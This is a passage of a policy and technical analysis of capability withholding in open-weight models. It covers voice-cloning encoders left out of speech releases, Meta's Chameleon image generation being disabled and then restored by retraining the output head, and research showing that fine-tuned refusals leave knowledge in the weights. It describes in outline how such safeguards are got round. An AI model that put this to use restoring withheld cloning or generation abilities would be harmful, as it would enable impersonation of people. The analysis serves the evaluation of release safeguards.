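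The degree of separation also varies within this family. Deng and colleagues tested a version that duplicated only the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes items individually, while the attention weights served both tasks. A developer who deleted the generation expert from that version would still publish attention weights trained partly to generate images. In BAGEL's final design, the generation expert has its own copy of all the language model's trainable weights.

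### Comparing the designs

The table applies when the developer wants the model to keep producing written answers. The backbone entries describe what the published weights would still contain after the deletion.

| Design | Removable part | What stays in the backbone | Cost to wanted functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder joined to a language model (Muse Glimmer) | Image encoder and projection | Text abilities, and anything the language model learned about using image features | None for typed questions, but the model can no longer read images |
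| Adapters around an unchanged language model (Llama 3 experiments) | Encoders, adapters and text-to-speech system | The original text model | None for text |
| Separate speech generator (Qwen3-Omni) | Talker and the two smaller speech components | Understanding of speech, images and text, and the ability to write what a voice should say | None for written answers |
| Shared attention with separate generation weights (BAGEL) | Generation expert and image decoder | Understanding of images and prompts, probably including features useful for drawing | None for ordinary questions about images, but possible changes in conversations with generated images |
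| Early fusion with a shared vocabulary (Chameleon) | Image rows of the output head and image decoder | Nearly all of the ability to predict image codes | None for written answers if input and output use separate tables |

Written answers get only slightly worse in every row, so the designs differ mainly in what remains in the backbone. A test that measures only damage to wanted functions would therefore miss the main weakness of early fusion.

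### Why developers choose unified designs

Developers have reasons to combine media closely even if doing so makes a capability harder to withhold. Deng and colleagues argue that narrow connections between understanding and generation lose information, and that removing these bottlenecks helps a model learn from long sequences of text and pictures. BAGEL developed basic understanding and image generation first during training, and more complex editing later. *SenseNova-U1* (2026), on another unified model, argues that a shared representation can support both analysis and creation. Its developers expect the next generation of AI to come from unified architectures instead of increasingly complex collections of modules.

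So far, the evidence is mixed on whether combining understanding and generation in one model improves both. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports a controlled study in which each task provided useful training signals for the other, but whether both improved depended on the architecture. *What Generation Knows* (2026) concludes that unified architectures have not yet produced effective synergy between the two.

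Training one set of weights for several media can also harm a model's performance. *Get Large Language Models Ready to Speak* (2024) describes an extreme example, TTS-Llama, a speech model trained from Llama with 4,096 speech codes added to its vocabulary. TTS-Llama scored 27.2 percent on MMLU, barely better than guessing. MoLE-Llama, a related model trained for both speech and text questions, scored 54.8 percent.

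Deng and colleagues compared shared and separate weights more directly. Starting from a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, they trained one version with shared weights, one with separate feed-forward weights and one with two full experts, using the same data and amount of computation for each. The version with two full experts had the lowest error on image generation and generally the lowest on understanding. This is good evidence that a capable unified model does not need shared weights, though it comes from a small model and measures training error, not performance in use. Separate weights also roughly double the parameters a user has to store.

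A design like BAGEL's therefore seems a better choice than Chameleon's for a developer that may later want to withhold image generation. It preserves the close interaction between media and still has a large part of the model that can be withheld. The developer has to choose before training, because separating the weights of a finished early-fusion model is much harder.

*What Generation Knows* describes a shift in recent models from a single shared network towards specialised visual pathways. *SenseNova-U1* emphasises a single architecture, but An and colleagues list one version as having 8 billion effective parameters out of 18 billion in total, which suggests that some of its weights are specialised. A reviewer therefore needs to check which weights handle each task, rather than rely on the developer's description. Some recent designs still use a shared vocabulary. An and colleagues include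 LongCat-Next, from April 2026, among the models that represent different media as discrete codes in a unified scheme.

Withholding separate image-generation weights cannot remove everything that image generation uses. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* found that combining understanding and generation was beneficial when the two tasks relied on shared knowledge or abilities, in areas ranging from geometry to spatial reasoning. A model needs that knowledge to interpret pictures as well as to draw them, so a developer who wants to keep image understanding has to release the weights that contain it.

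## Releasing a speech model without the part that copies voices

Speech models offer the clearest examples of withholding weights so far. A model that can imitate anyone's voice often has a small component that extracts the voice from a recording. Without it, the model can still speak in preset voices. Mistral, Kyutai, ByteDance and Microsoft have all released speech models without this component. Their reasons differed, and some of the withheld components are harder to replace than others.

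### From a recording to an imitated voice

A speech model that imitates people needs the words to speak and a description of the voice. Two short formulas describe the process:

*v* = *E*(*r*)

speech = *D*(*G*(text, *v*))

The encoder *E* turns a recording *r* into a set of numbers, *v*, that describes the voice. The generator *G* uses the text and *v* to produce codes for the new speech, and the decoder *D* turns those codes into a sound wave.

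In Voxtral TTS, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, *E* and *D* are the two halves of an audio codec, which compresses sound into codes and then restores it. Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026), in *Voxtral TTS*, describe an encoder that reduces each second of sound, originally 24,000 measurements, to 12.5 frames of 37 codes each. One code in each frame follows the words and has 8,192 possible values. The other 36 describe the sound in finer detail and have 21 possible values each. The number of bits in a frame is therefore

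log₂ 8,192 + 36 × log₂ 21 ≈ 13 + 158 = 171

A ten-second recording becomes 125 frames, or about 21,400 bits, which is less than 3 kilobytes.

These few codes preserve much of the speaker's identity. Liu and colleagues encoded and decoded a set of recordings, then used a separate network to compare the voices before and after. The codec scored 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. Voxtral therefore needs no separate speaker encoder, unlike NAVER Cloud's model.

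Voxtral's generator takes the codes that the encoder produces from a voice recording, followed by the text, and generates new speech in the same voice. During training, it received a recording of a voice and the transcript of another passage, and had to predict the codes for that passage. This required it to learn which features of a voice to carry over and how they should sound in new sentences. Much of the ability to imitate a voice is therefore in the generator, and the encoder only supplies the example.

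Kyutai TTS, a model from the French research laboratory Kyutai, has a separate speaker encoder that turns a ten-second clip into a voice embedding, a fixed-size set of numbers (Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025, *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling*). The backbone receives the embedding through cross-attention layers and can use up to five embeddings at once to generate a conversation. The speaker encoder started as a copy of the encoder in Mimi, Kyutai's audio codec, and the researchers then trained part of it together with the generator. Because the two encoders are separate, Kyutai could publish all of Mimi and withhold only the speaker encoder.

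### Why ready-made voices still work

The description *v* does not depend on the text, so a developer can run the encoder once on a recording of a consenting speaker, save the result and publish it with the generator and decoder. The second formula does not contain *E*, so a saved voice works exactly as well as one the encoder has just produced. Withholding the encoder nearly always passes the dependency test, because the model can no longer take in a new voice but its speech in the saved voices stays the same.

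Saved voices are also faster to use. Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, the guide to a later, smaller model, recommends them because they load very quickly, whereas processing a recording is relatively slow.

Users lose the ability to add voices themselves. On Hugging Face, where Mistral published Voxtral, people have asked for Dutch voices, for more voices in languages other than English and French, and for a way to make their own. Mistral could satisfy some of them by publishing more voices, but anyone who wants the model to speak in their own voice would need Mistral to encode their recording for them.

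The generator can also still follow any description it receives. Mistral could not simply delete this ability from Voxtral, because the generator processes its own latest codes at every step to produce what comes next, and it uses the same parameters to process the codes of a stranger's voice. To remove more of the capability, a developer would have to train a generator on a few fixed voices from the start, so that it learned little about imitating new ones.

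### Voxtral TTS and the question of motive

Mistral released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. According to Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), the model has a backbone of 3.4 billion parameters, an acoustic network of 390 million that fills in the detailed codes, and a codec of 300 million. The codec's encoder and decoder mirror each other, so the encoder probably has about 150 million parameters, less than 4 percent of the total.

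The public version comes with 20 preset voices and no encoder. The clearest source for this is *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide from vLLM, whose software Mistral recommends for running the model. A user who supplies a recording to imitate gets an error message because the software cannot find the encoder's weights.

Readers of the publicity could easily miss that the release lacks the encoder. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues advertise voice imitation from three seconds of audio and announce the release of the weights, but don't mention the missing encoder. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs* said that Mistral was releasing the full model weights. A reviewer therefore needs to inspect the files and test the capability before recording what a release contains.

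Mistral's model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, gives no safety reason for withholding the part that copies voices. It directs people who want other voices to AI Studio, Mistral's own platform. According to Mistral's *Text to Speech*, customers there can clone a voice from two or three seconds of audio. Mistral's *Voices* forbids them to impersonate others or to clone a voice without explicit consent. People can therefore still clone voices with Voxtral, but through a paid service where Mistral can see who they are and close the accounts of those who break the rules.

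There is good evidence of a commercial motive. In a blind comparison by Liu and colleagues, listeners preferred Voxtral to a model from ElevenLabs, a leading speech company, 58.3 percent of the time when both models used ready-made voices and 68.4 percent when both imitated a recording. Voxtral's lead was therefore larger in voice imitation, the feature Mistral reserved for paying customers. VentureBeat describes Mistral's general strategy as giving away weights to attract users and earning money from platform services and customisation.

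The licence is weaker evidence. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* notes that earlier Voxtral models allowed commercial use and this one does not. But Mistral attributes the restriction to the recordings used for the preset voices, some of which came with the same non-commercial licence.

Mistral's next release, in October 2026, was Voxtral 3, which consists of three models that transcribe speech and one that generates it. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) reports that none of the four can be downloaded, a first for the Voxtral range, and that customers who want to run the whole system on their own servers must contact Mistral's sales team. Fear of voice cloning cannot explain why Mistral withheld the transcription models, since they do not generate speech. Its reason for withholding the encoder in March remains unclear, because a company can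 want both to prevent fraud and to sell a service.

Someone trying to restore the capability lacks the same file whatever the developer's motive for withholding it, but a reviewer should still consider that motive. A developer that withholds a component to sell access has reason to stop once casual users cannot get the feature for free, and it may never test how hard it would be for a skilled person to build a replacement. It may also supply the component to customers. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told VentureBeat that the company has no problem giving weights to businesses and helping them customise the models. If those weights include the encoder, it could also leak from any customer's servers.

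### Releases with a stated safety reason

Kyutai was much more explicit when it released Kyutai TTS, a 1.8-billion-parameter model for English and French, in July 2025. It wrote that it was holding back voice cloning "to prevent abuse", and added on the project page that it wanted to make sure people's voices are only cloned with their consent. It had considered audio watermarks but judged them too easy to remove, and chose to publish only voice embeddings that it had computed itself.

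Users received hundreds of these voices and could add more by donating their own. Between June 2025 and February 2026, Kyutai received 374 recordings and accepted 228 after verification. Under Kyutai's *Terms of Use*, donors agree that Kyutai may publish both the recording and the embedding under an open licence. These terms obtain donors' consent but do not keep their voices private. People who are losing their speech to an illness, for example, might want a model that speaks in their old voice, but to get one this way they would have to let everyone else use that voice too.

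Kyutai did release voice cloning in a smaller model, which has 750 million parameters. On a test of how closely the cloned voice resembles the original speaker, Kyutai reports 74.9 percent for the smaller model and 80.9 percent for the main one. Kyutai reasoned that publishing the smaller model seemed safe because its score was in line with existing systems such as CSM, an open-weight speech model. This argument concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

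By the same argument, withholding the main model's speaker encoder denied impersonators a clear improvement in French, but a much less certain one in English. In a comparison on news articles, Kyutai found that CSM resembled the original speaker more closely than Kyutai TTS in English, scoring 82.5 percent against 77.1, though CSM strayed from the script about twice as often. In French, Kyutai TTS scored 78.7 percent for resemblance, and no rival in the comparison scored above 63.8.

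ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its speech model MegaTTS3 without the encoder of WavVAE, the model's codec. Without the encoder, users can generate speech only in voices that someone with the encoder has already processed. *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, by a user named twpc, attributes the decision to security concerns, a second-hand account of ByteDance's reason, and asks the company to reverse it.

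twpc argues that withholding the encoder limits research and that a full release would let the community find and fix vulnerabilities. The point about research is fair, since outsiders cannot study a component they do not have. The point about vulnerabilities applies better to ordinary software. A programmer can repair a bug that lets an intruder in, but a cloning model that copies a stranger's voice is working as its developer designed it, and no repair would reach the copies that people already have.

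Microsoft withheld the voice-copying component from its real-time VibeVoice model after it had already published the largest VibeVoice model, which can imitate a recorded voice. Copies of the largest model survive, so someone who wants to clone a voice can use one of those instead.

### Why an access form is not withholding

Kyutai took a different approach with Pocket TTS, which it released in January 2026. The model has only 100 million parameters, and Kyutai reports that it runs about six times faster than real time on two laptop processor cores. Anyone can download the version without voice cloning. According to the model card, visitors must log in and review a set of conditions before they can access the version that clones voices. The terms forbid cloning without the speaker's explicit and lawful consent.

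A form like this deters people who are merely curious, sets out the rules for everyone else, and gives the developer a record of who accepted them. If the developer reviews applications by hand, it can refuse some. But the form controls only one place to download the model. Everyone who gets through it receives the complete weights and can pass them on to people who never saw the rules.

Kyutai published the model under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone redistribute it if they credit Kyutai. The project OpenEnsemble made a public copy of the English cloning weights, *pocket-tts*, so that its users could install the model "without the upstream access gate". OpenEnsemble credits Kyutai and repeats the ban on cloning without consent, but anyone can download the file without logging in or agreeing to anything. Another third party offers a converted version, *Pocket TTS ONNX*, that includes the encoder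 for new voices.

Neither copy required anyone to defeat a safeguard, and a person who wants the cloning version of Pocket TTS only has to find another download page. No outsider received the encoder missing from Kyutai TTS, so there is no copy to share, and a person who wants it has to steal it or build a substitute.

A stricter licence would have made the form somewhat more effective. If Kyutai had forbidden redistribution, it could have asked hosting sites to remove the copies. Such takedowns hinder casual users, but private copies would still have spread. Download figures suggest that the form deterred few people. Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech*, a listing from about April 2026, shows 32,600 downloads for the version behind the form and 35,800 for the one without cloning. These figures are only a rough guide because they include automatic downloads by other software and exclude downloads of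 the copies.

A reviewer should therefore treat Pocket TTS as a model released with voice cloning. The version without cloning is useful to a company that does not want the feature in its product, but it does not reduce what an impersonator can do while the version with cloning is available.

| Release | What the developer kept back | Stated reason | What a downloader could do |
|---|---|---|---|
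| Voxtral TTS | Codec encoder | None related to safety | Use 20 preset voices |
| Kyutai TTS | Speaker encoder | Preventing abuse and protecting consent | Use hundreds of voices, or donate one |
| MegaTTS3 | Codec encoder | Security, according to a user | Use voices already encoded |
| VibeVoice, real-time model | Component for creating voices | Fewer deepfakes and faster responses | Use 25 ready-made voices |
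| Pocket TTS | Nothing, once a user has accepted the conditions | Terms require the speaker's consent | Clone any recorded voice |

### Getting a new voice without the encoder

The formulas also show how withholding can fail. A user who wants a particular voice can find a suitable *v* without the original encoder, retrain *G* to speak in that voice, or switch to another model. Developers usually reply that a measure can be worth taking even if people can get round it, because the extra effort deters some of them. The strength of that reply depends on who has to make the effort and how often.

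Finding *v* without the original encoder requires building a substitute compatible with the released parts. The size of the missing component is a poor guide to how hard this is. Voxtral's encoder is a small fraction of the model, and the public files still contain the generator's ability to imitate voices. The public decoder also contains the relation between codes and sound, which someone building a substitute can use. daily.dev's *A guide to voice cloning on Voxtral with a missing encoder* reports that the codes for a target recording can be reconstructed without Mistral's encoder. Establishing how convincing the resulting imitations are would take listening tests.

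Kyutai's design seems to give outsiders less help in recreating the withheld speaker encoder. Its voice embeddings have their own format, which the public codec cannot turn back into sound, so outsiders can learn less from the codec about what the encoder should produce. A developer that publishes many ready-made voices with the original recordings also gives outsiders many examples of the encoder's inputs and outputs, so it should consider how many voices its users need.

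Building a substitute encoder takes skill, and most people who might misuse a speech model will not attempt it. But as with removing a language model's safeguards, only one person has to succeed and publish the result. Withholding the encoder protects against this kind of failure only until someone publishes a working substitute, and a developer should not count on that protection lasting as long as the model stays in use.

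Retraining the generator on a target voice is different because the work must be repeated for each new victim. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on recordings of one person until it speaks in that person's voice. This takes computing power, some skill and usually far more audio than cloning with an encoder. Mistral's own services give a rough idea of how much more. Its basic cloning needs two or three seconds of audio, whereas its Pro Voice service needs 30 minutes, at least 600 times as much. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* describes Pro Voice as a more faithful adaptation for professional use, so a fraudster content with a crude imitation might manage with less.

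The need for more audio protects some people better than others. A fraudster can get a few seconds of almost anyone's speech from a voicemail greeting or a short video. Half an hour of clear speech is easy to find for a politician or a podcaster, but not for most private individuals. If fine-tuning were the only way to copy voices without the encoder, withholding the encoder would substantially protect most people from scams that imitate a relative, but would do much less to prevent fake recordings of public figures.

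The most serious weakness of the measure is that an impersonator can also use another open model. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, recommends several speech models that people can run at home. One of them, Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, clones voices, speaks ten languages and takes up 2.5 gigabytes, and its licence allows commercial use. Pocket TTS clones voices on a laptop, in six languages. An impersonator who can use either model does not need to rebuild Voxtral's encoder, so Mistral delays them only by the time it takes to choose a different model.

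Withholding the encoder now denies users only whatever advantage Voxtral's imitations have over those of the best open alternative. That advantage could matter for a fraud that depends on fooling a close relative, or in a language that open cloning models handle badly. When Liu and colleagues compared Voxtral's imitations with those of ElevenLabs, listeners preferred Voxtral 79.8 percent of the time in Hindi and 49.4 percent in Dutch. These figures do not directly measure Voxtral's advantage over open models, because ElevenLabs is not one. But they show how much an advantage can vary between languages, so an average score could hide the languages in which withholding the encoder helps most.

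There is also an argument for withholding even when alternatives exist. Kyutai released its smaller cloning model because systems of similar quality were already available. If every developer reasons this way, each release justifies the next, and small improvements add up to a large one that nobody decided to allow. A developer that holds back does not contribute to this, but it cannot stop the others, and it immediately disadvantages people with legitimate reasons to clone a voice.

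Users of most of these releases lose fairly little without the encoder, because ready-made voices are enough for customer service, navigation or reading an article aloud. A developer can therefore justify withholding the encoder even if it expects only a modest benefit. To estimate that benefit, it should compare its model's voice cloning with that of the best open model in each language it supports, and repeat the comparison as new models appear. If open models catch up, it can publish the encoder.

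## Meta's Chameleon: image generation disabled, then restored

Little has been published on what it takes to restore the missing capability in the open speech models. Much more has been published on Chameleon, a family of text-and-image models that Meta released in June 2024 with image generation disabled. Outside researchers restored it within weeks. They reported what the work required, several failed attempts to improve on the result, and an experiment that suggests where the ability had been all along.

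### What Meta said it was releasing

Meta built Chameleon by early fusion, training a single network to read and write both text and images. On 18 June 2024, Meta (2024) announced that it was releasing "key components" of two versions, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, under a research-only licence. Outside researchers usually call the larger one Chameleon-30B. Both versions accepted text and images but produced only text. Meta said it had tuned them for safety but that risks remained, and added, "At this time, we are not releasing the Chameleon image generation model."

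Meta did not explicitly say why. But that sentence comes just after the one about remaining risks, and in the next one Meta says it hopes researchers will design new ways to detect and reduce risks. Safety was therefore probably at least part of the reason.

Readers of Meta's newsroom could easily have missed the restriction. Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* also mentions "key components" and praises Chameleon's ability to output any combination of text and images, but it never states that the public version can't produce images.

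People had to request access to the files and wait for Meta to email them a download link, according to Ecosyste.ms' *chameleon*, which reproduces the project's instructions.

### Whether the download included the image decoder

Chameleon needs both its output head and its image decoder to produce a picture. Neither announcement says which of these Meta left out or altered. Hugging Face's *Chameleon*, the documentation for a widely used software version of the model, says the "image generation module is not released yet", which suggests a file was missing.

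Meta's download included the decoder. When engineers converted Meta's files for Hugging Face's software library, their script skipped the decoder weights, so the weights must have been in the files. The engineers noted in a code comment that the library did not generate images yet. The setup guide for Alpha-VLLM's *Lumina-mGPT*, an image generator based on Chameleon, also directs users to Meta's original files because the Hugging Face version lacks the decoder.

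Hugging Face's version therefore left out more than Meta's did. It could still interpret images without the decoder, so Meta could have omitted the decoder without losing the functions it wanted to keep.

### Abnormal weights in the output head

In *ANOLE*, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) restored image generation in the smaller Chameleon model and named the result Anole. They expected this to work because Chameleon had learned from images as well as text during pretraining.

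The team explained how it found the problem in a later ICLR Blogposts article, *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*. The released Chameleon could describe a picture well, so its image encoder and backbone seemed to be working, which left the output head as the possible source. When the researchers plotted the head's weights, the rows for image tokens looked abnormal, "as if noise has been added". The abnormality disappeared after they retrained those rows.

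Damage there would not have stopped Chameleon from reading images because, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the model uses separate tables for input and output.

It would have been natural to assume that Meta had used fine-tuning to teach Chameleon not to draw. Meta did tune the models for safety, and training on text-only answers does make image tokens less likely. But such training should leave a different trace. At each prediction, basic gradient training changes the row for token *i* in proportion to

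(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) *h*

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for the backbone's correction. When the correct answer is always text, *y*ᵢ is 0 for every image token. Each step then pushes all the image rows away from the same *h*, by an amount that shrinks as *p*ᵢ approaches zero, so the rows should drift in similar directions. A disturbance that looks like noise is more consistent with Meta having overwritten the rows or added random numbers to them.

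This is an inference from a plot of the weights, and Meta's announcements do not say how it blocked image output. Meta may have both damaged the rows and trained the model not to generate images. But if fine-tuning the backbone had been a major part of the block, retraining the output head alone probably would not have restored image generation.

The case also has features of both withholding and suppression. It counts as suppression because Meta published a number for every parameter. But if Meta replaced the original image rows with noise, it never released the original values, and the effect was the same as withholding them.

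### What the restoration cost

Chern and colleagues kept the rest of the model fixed and trained fewer than 40 million parameters, which is consistent with the damaged part's size of about 34 million weights. They used 5,859 images, or about 6 million image tokens according to *Anole*, the project page of their laboratory, GAIR. Training took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre processors, or about four processor-hours, which a student could afford to rent.

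Align-Anything's *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline* describes a separate project that also enabled Chameleon-7B to generate images, using about 4,600 pictures.

Restoring image generation mainly took skill in diagnosing how Meta had disabled it, and only the first team needed that skill. Chern and colleagues published their weights, training code and data, so anyone else who wanted a version of Chameleon that could generate images only had to download Anole.

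They judged the pictures by eye, and their paper gives no scores. The examples include a convincing cup of coffee beside a croissant, an impressionist café and an illustrated recipe for cooking eggs. These show that the capability had returned, but not how often the model produced a good picture.

### Training on four pictures of faces

In a later experiment, the team retrained the disabled Chameleon's output head on only four pictures, all of human faces. The resulting model could generate images of camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys. A model cannot learn what a camel looks like from four portraits, so that knowledge must already have been in the weights the team left unchanged.

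Four pictures contain 4,096 image tokens and Chameleon has 8,192 image codes, so at least half of the codes never appeared as a correct answer during this training. The model could still generate images of subjects it had not been shown.

The training formula suggests how this could work. Each code covers an area of about 16 by 16 pixels, so it represents something like an edge or a patch of brown texture rather than a whole object. When a code is the correct answer, training adds a little of *h* to its row, so the row for a brown texture comes to resemble the backbone's output at places where brown texture belongs. If that output is similar in a portrait and a picture of a camel, a row learned from the portrait will also work for the camel. The backbone determines how the patches are arranged, and the output head only has to translate that arrangement into codes.

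The team similarly hypothesizes that the backbone learned about images during pretraining, and that retraining the head only draws out that knowledge. Chameleon's image generation was therefore a latent capability.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The team shows selected pictures without a success rate, so the model may have failed on many other subjects. And if Meta added noise to the original rows without fully replacing them, some of the original information may have survived and made the task easier. Comparing the result with completely random rows would show whether this happened, but the ICLR Blogposts article does not include that comparison. Still, the ability to generate a camel image came from weights that Meta had published.

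### Where the cheap repair fell short

Anole often failed to follow instructions, and more data helped little. The team first expanded the training set to 30,000 high-quality images and saw no noticeable improvement. For example, when asked for a city at night with pavements and pedestrians, the model left out the pedestrians. The team then added 100,000 images made with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Faces and waterfalls improved somewhat, but the model still ignored details such as a person holding a guitar, and it did not clearly improve even on prompts from its training set.

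The model drew some subjects well, such as animals, and others badly, whatever images the team used. This supports the explanation for the experiment with faces. If the output head had been learning to draw, another 100,000 pictures should have taught it new subjects. The head seems to have been limited by what the backbone already contained.

The same repair worked better on the larger Chameleon. Its pictures were more detailed and included more of what the prompts asked for, such as rising smoke or a sunset. It scored about 10 percent higher on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts. The team used the same training settings for both models, so the larger model did not need more training pictures to restore its image generation.

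Training every parameter under the original settings left the model producing only striped images. In a later attempt, the training error fell from about 5 to 0.005, but the images became completely chaotic. Training so many parameters may have damaged knowledge that the more limited repair left intact.

A failure like this one could mislead a developer testing its own safeguard. If Meta had tried only full retraining, it could have seen the stripes and concluded that its block was strong. A failed attempt shows only that one method did not work, and a method that takes much less compute might still succeed.

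The team later got full training to work by adding a second measure of error, based on the whole picture. Its 7-billion-parameter model then scored more than 0.39 on GenEval, about the same as the version of Chameleon that Meta had withheld. Outsiders had therefore recovered roughly the original performance on this test, though doing so took more resources than the first repair.

*Lumina-mGPT* (2024), published in August, went further by building a text-to-image generator from both sizes of Meta's released weights. Its developers chose those weights because they had limited training resources, and found that the knowledge in the weights greatly sped up learning. They report image quality on par with modern diffusion models, the leading type of image generator at the time. In May 2025, *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) used Anole to study models that draw pictures as part of their reasoning.

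### What Meta could have done instead

The easiest improvement would have been to leave out the image decoder. Users would then have had to build a replacement as well as repair the output head. Restoring image generation would have taken more work but still been possible, because Meta had to publish the image encoder for the model to read pictures, and users could have used it to train a new decoder, as they could for NAVER Cloud's model.

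Deleting the image rows would have removed any information that remained under the noise. But the experiment with four faces suggests that new rows can be learned with little training, so the deletion would probably have made little difference.

Meta could also have retrained the backbone so that its output no longer indicated which image code should come next. This would have targeted the part of the model that held the ability, but it might also have damaged image understanding, and users could have tried to reverse it with further training.

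Meta could have removed image generation more thoroughly by pretraining a separate version that took images as input but was never trained to predict them. Training measures the error for each token separately, so a developer can ignore the errors on image tokens. The backbone would then probably have learned much less about how to compose pictures. But Meta would have had to pay for another pretraining run, and the resulting model would have been less useful for studying Chameleon itself, which was designed to both read and generate images.

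If Meta considered image generation too risky to release, it could have withheld all the weights and given researchers access to the model through its own servers. Researchers could then have studied the model's answers but not its internal workings, and would have depended on Meta to keep the service running.

There was also a case for releasing image generation openly, with some safety training. Chern and colleagues warn that they did nothing to make Anole's pictures safe, so the version that reached the public had no image safeguards. Determined users could have removed Meta's safeguards, but ordinary users would probably have kept them. The extra risk from an open release may also have been small. Good open image generators already existed, and matching them was still an achievement for *Lumina-mGPT* two months later. By the same reasoning, Anole probably did little harm.

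Meta itself could have tried to restore image generation before choosing any of these options. The attempt would have taken four processor-hours, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train Chameleon.

### What the ban on enabling disabled functions adds

Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) lets people modify the model for noncommercial research, but forbids them "to enable functionality disabled by Meta". Meta's acceptable use policy for the model contains the same ban. The ban's plain wording seems to prohibit making Anole, yet Chern and colleagues released Anole under Chameleon's licence.

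They could have argued that the licence expressly allows modifications and that Meta had said only that it was "not releasing" an image generation model, not that it had disabled a function. A developer that wants to rely on such a ban should name the disabled functions.

If a user breaks the ban, Meta can terminate their licence, and the user must then delete the model. Anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same terms, so Meta could also cite those terms when asking a hosting site to remove a copy. This might deter universities and companies that care about their legal position, but it would do little to deter someone who wants to make abusive images, since that person would already be breaking other parts of the policy.

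The ban also did not stop people from using the restored model. Researchers were still building on Anole almost a year after the release, and a proposed addition to Hugging Face's documentation recommended it to people who wanted to generate images with Chameleon.

The ban may also discourage useful research. Meta said it hoped outsiders would develop ways to detect and reduce risks, but neither the licence nor the policy makes an exception for safety testing. A careful researcher might therefore not test how easily the block can be removed, even though the ban would not stop someone who ignores the terms. Meta could have allowed researchers to restore the function for testing if they reported the results privately and did not publish the restored weights.

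## Why a suppressed capability usually stays in the weights

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has the capability, and it largely stops changing the network once the outputs look right. The smallest change that produces those outputs usually redirects the model's behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. This is consistent with how little training it took to restore Chameleon's image generation, and researchers have found the same pattern in language models trained to refuse requests or to forget a subject.

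### What the training objective rewards

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse questions about nerve agents. It assembles examples, each with a request *x* and the reply *y* that it wants, which here is a refusal. The model gives every possible next token a probability *p*, and fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = average of [−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)] + *β* · KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

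The first part adds up how unlikely each token of the desired reply is under the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives it as the standard objective for fine-tuning. The second part is a kind of penalty that developers often add to protect the model's other abilities. In it, *p*₀ is the original model's probabilities, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities depart from them, and *β* sets the penalty's strength.

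Both parts of the objective depend on the weights only through the output probabilities. Two networks with identical output probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if one still contains the chemistry of nerve agents and the other has lost it. Nothing in the objective favours the network without the chemistry, and training starts from the one that has it.

The corrections also shrink as the model learns to refuse. If the probability *p* that the model begins its reply with a refusal is 2 percent, the loss on that first token is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Once training has raised *p* to 98 percent, the loss is about 0.02. The correction to the token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, which has fallen from 0.98 to 0.02. Training then has almost nothing left to correct, regardless of what the rest of the network can still do.

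The penalty makes erasure even less likely. Erasing one subject tends to damage related ones, as the attempts to cut out programming showed, and that damage would increase the penalty. Training a model to refuse a narrow set of requests changes it much less.

### Identical outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this argument directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. They did the same with a new network that had random starting weights.

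All three models then received up to 500 steps of training on Korean. The formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds. The same pattern appeared in models that had learned all four operations of arithmetic and then copied a model that had never learned multiplication or division.

For a developer who trains only on outputs, the best possible target is the behaviour of a model that never had the capability. The bilingual model matched that behaviour and still kept much of what it needed for Korean. The copied outputs were not responsible, because the new network learned from the same outputs and had no such advantage.

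### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Earlier experiments had pointed to this explanation. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small networks to count letters in artificial strings. They then fine-tuned a network that could count the letter *a* to count *b* instead, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. For those strings, the network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

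When *b* had been rare in pretraining and fine-tuning used a low learning rate, which keeps the adjustment at each step small, the network appeared to do that. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a*. Jain and colleagues call such a change a wrapper. If *f* is the original capability, the fine-tuned network computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is a small transformation of *f*'s output. The bias of −1,000 in the earlier worked example is a very simple wrapper.

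They also measured how quickly further training restored the old skill. The network could count *a* again after 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 if *b* had been rare. A comparison network that had learned to count *b* but not *a* needed 4,500. Having once known the task therefore saved many steps when *b* had been common, but only a modest number when it had been rare.

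The researchers repeated the test on small language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the model fine-tuned with the method that suppressed twists most, and for a control model pretrained on data without twists.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
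|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

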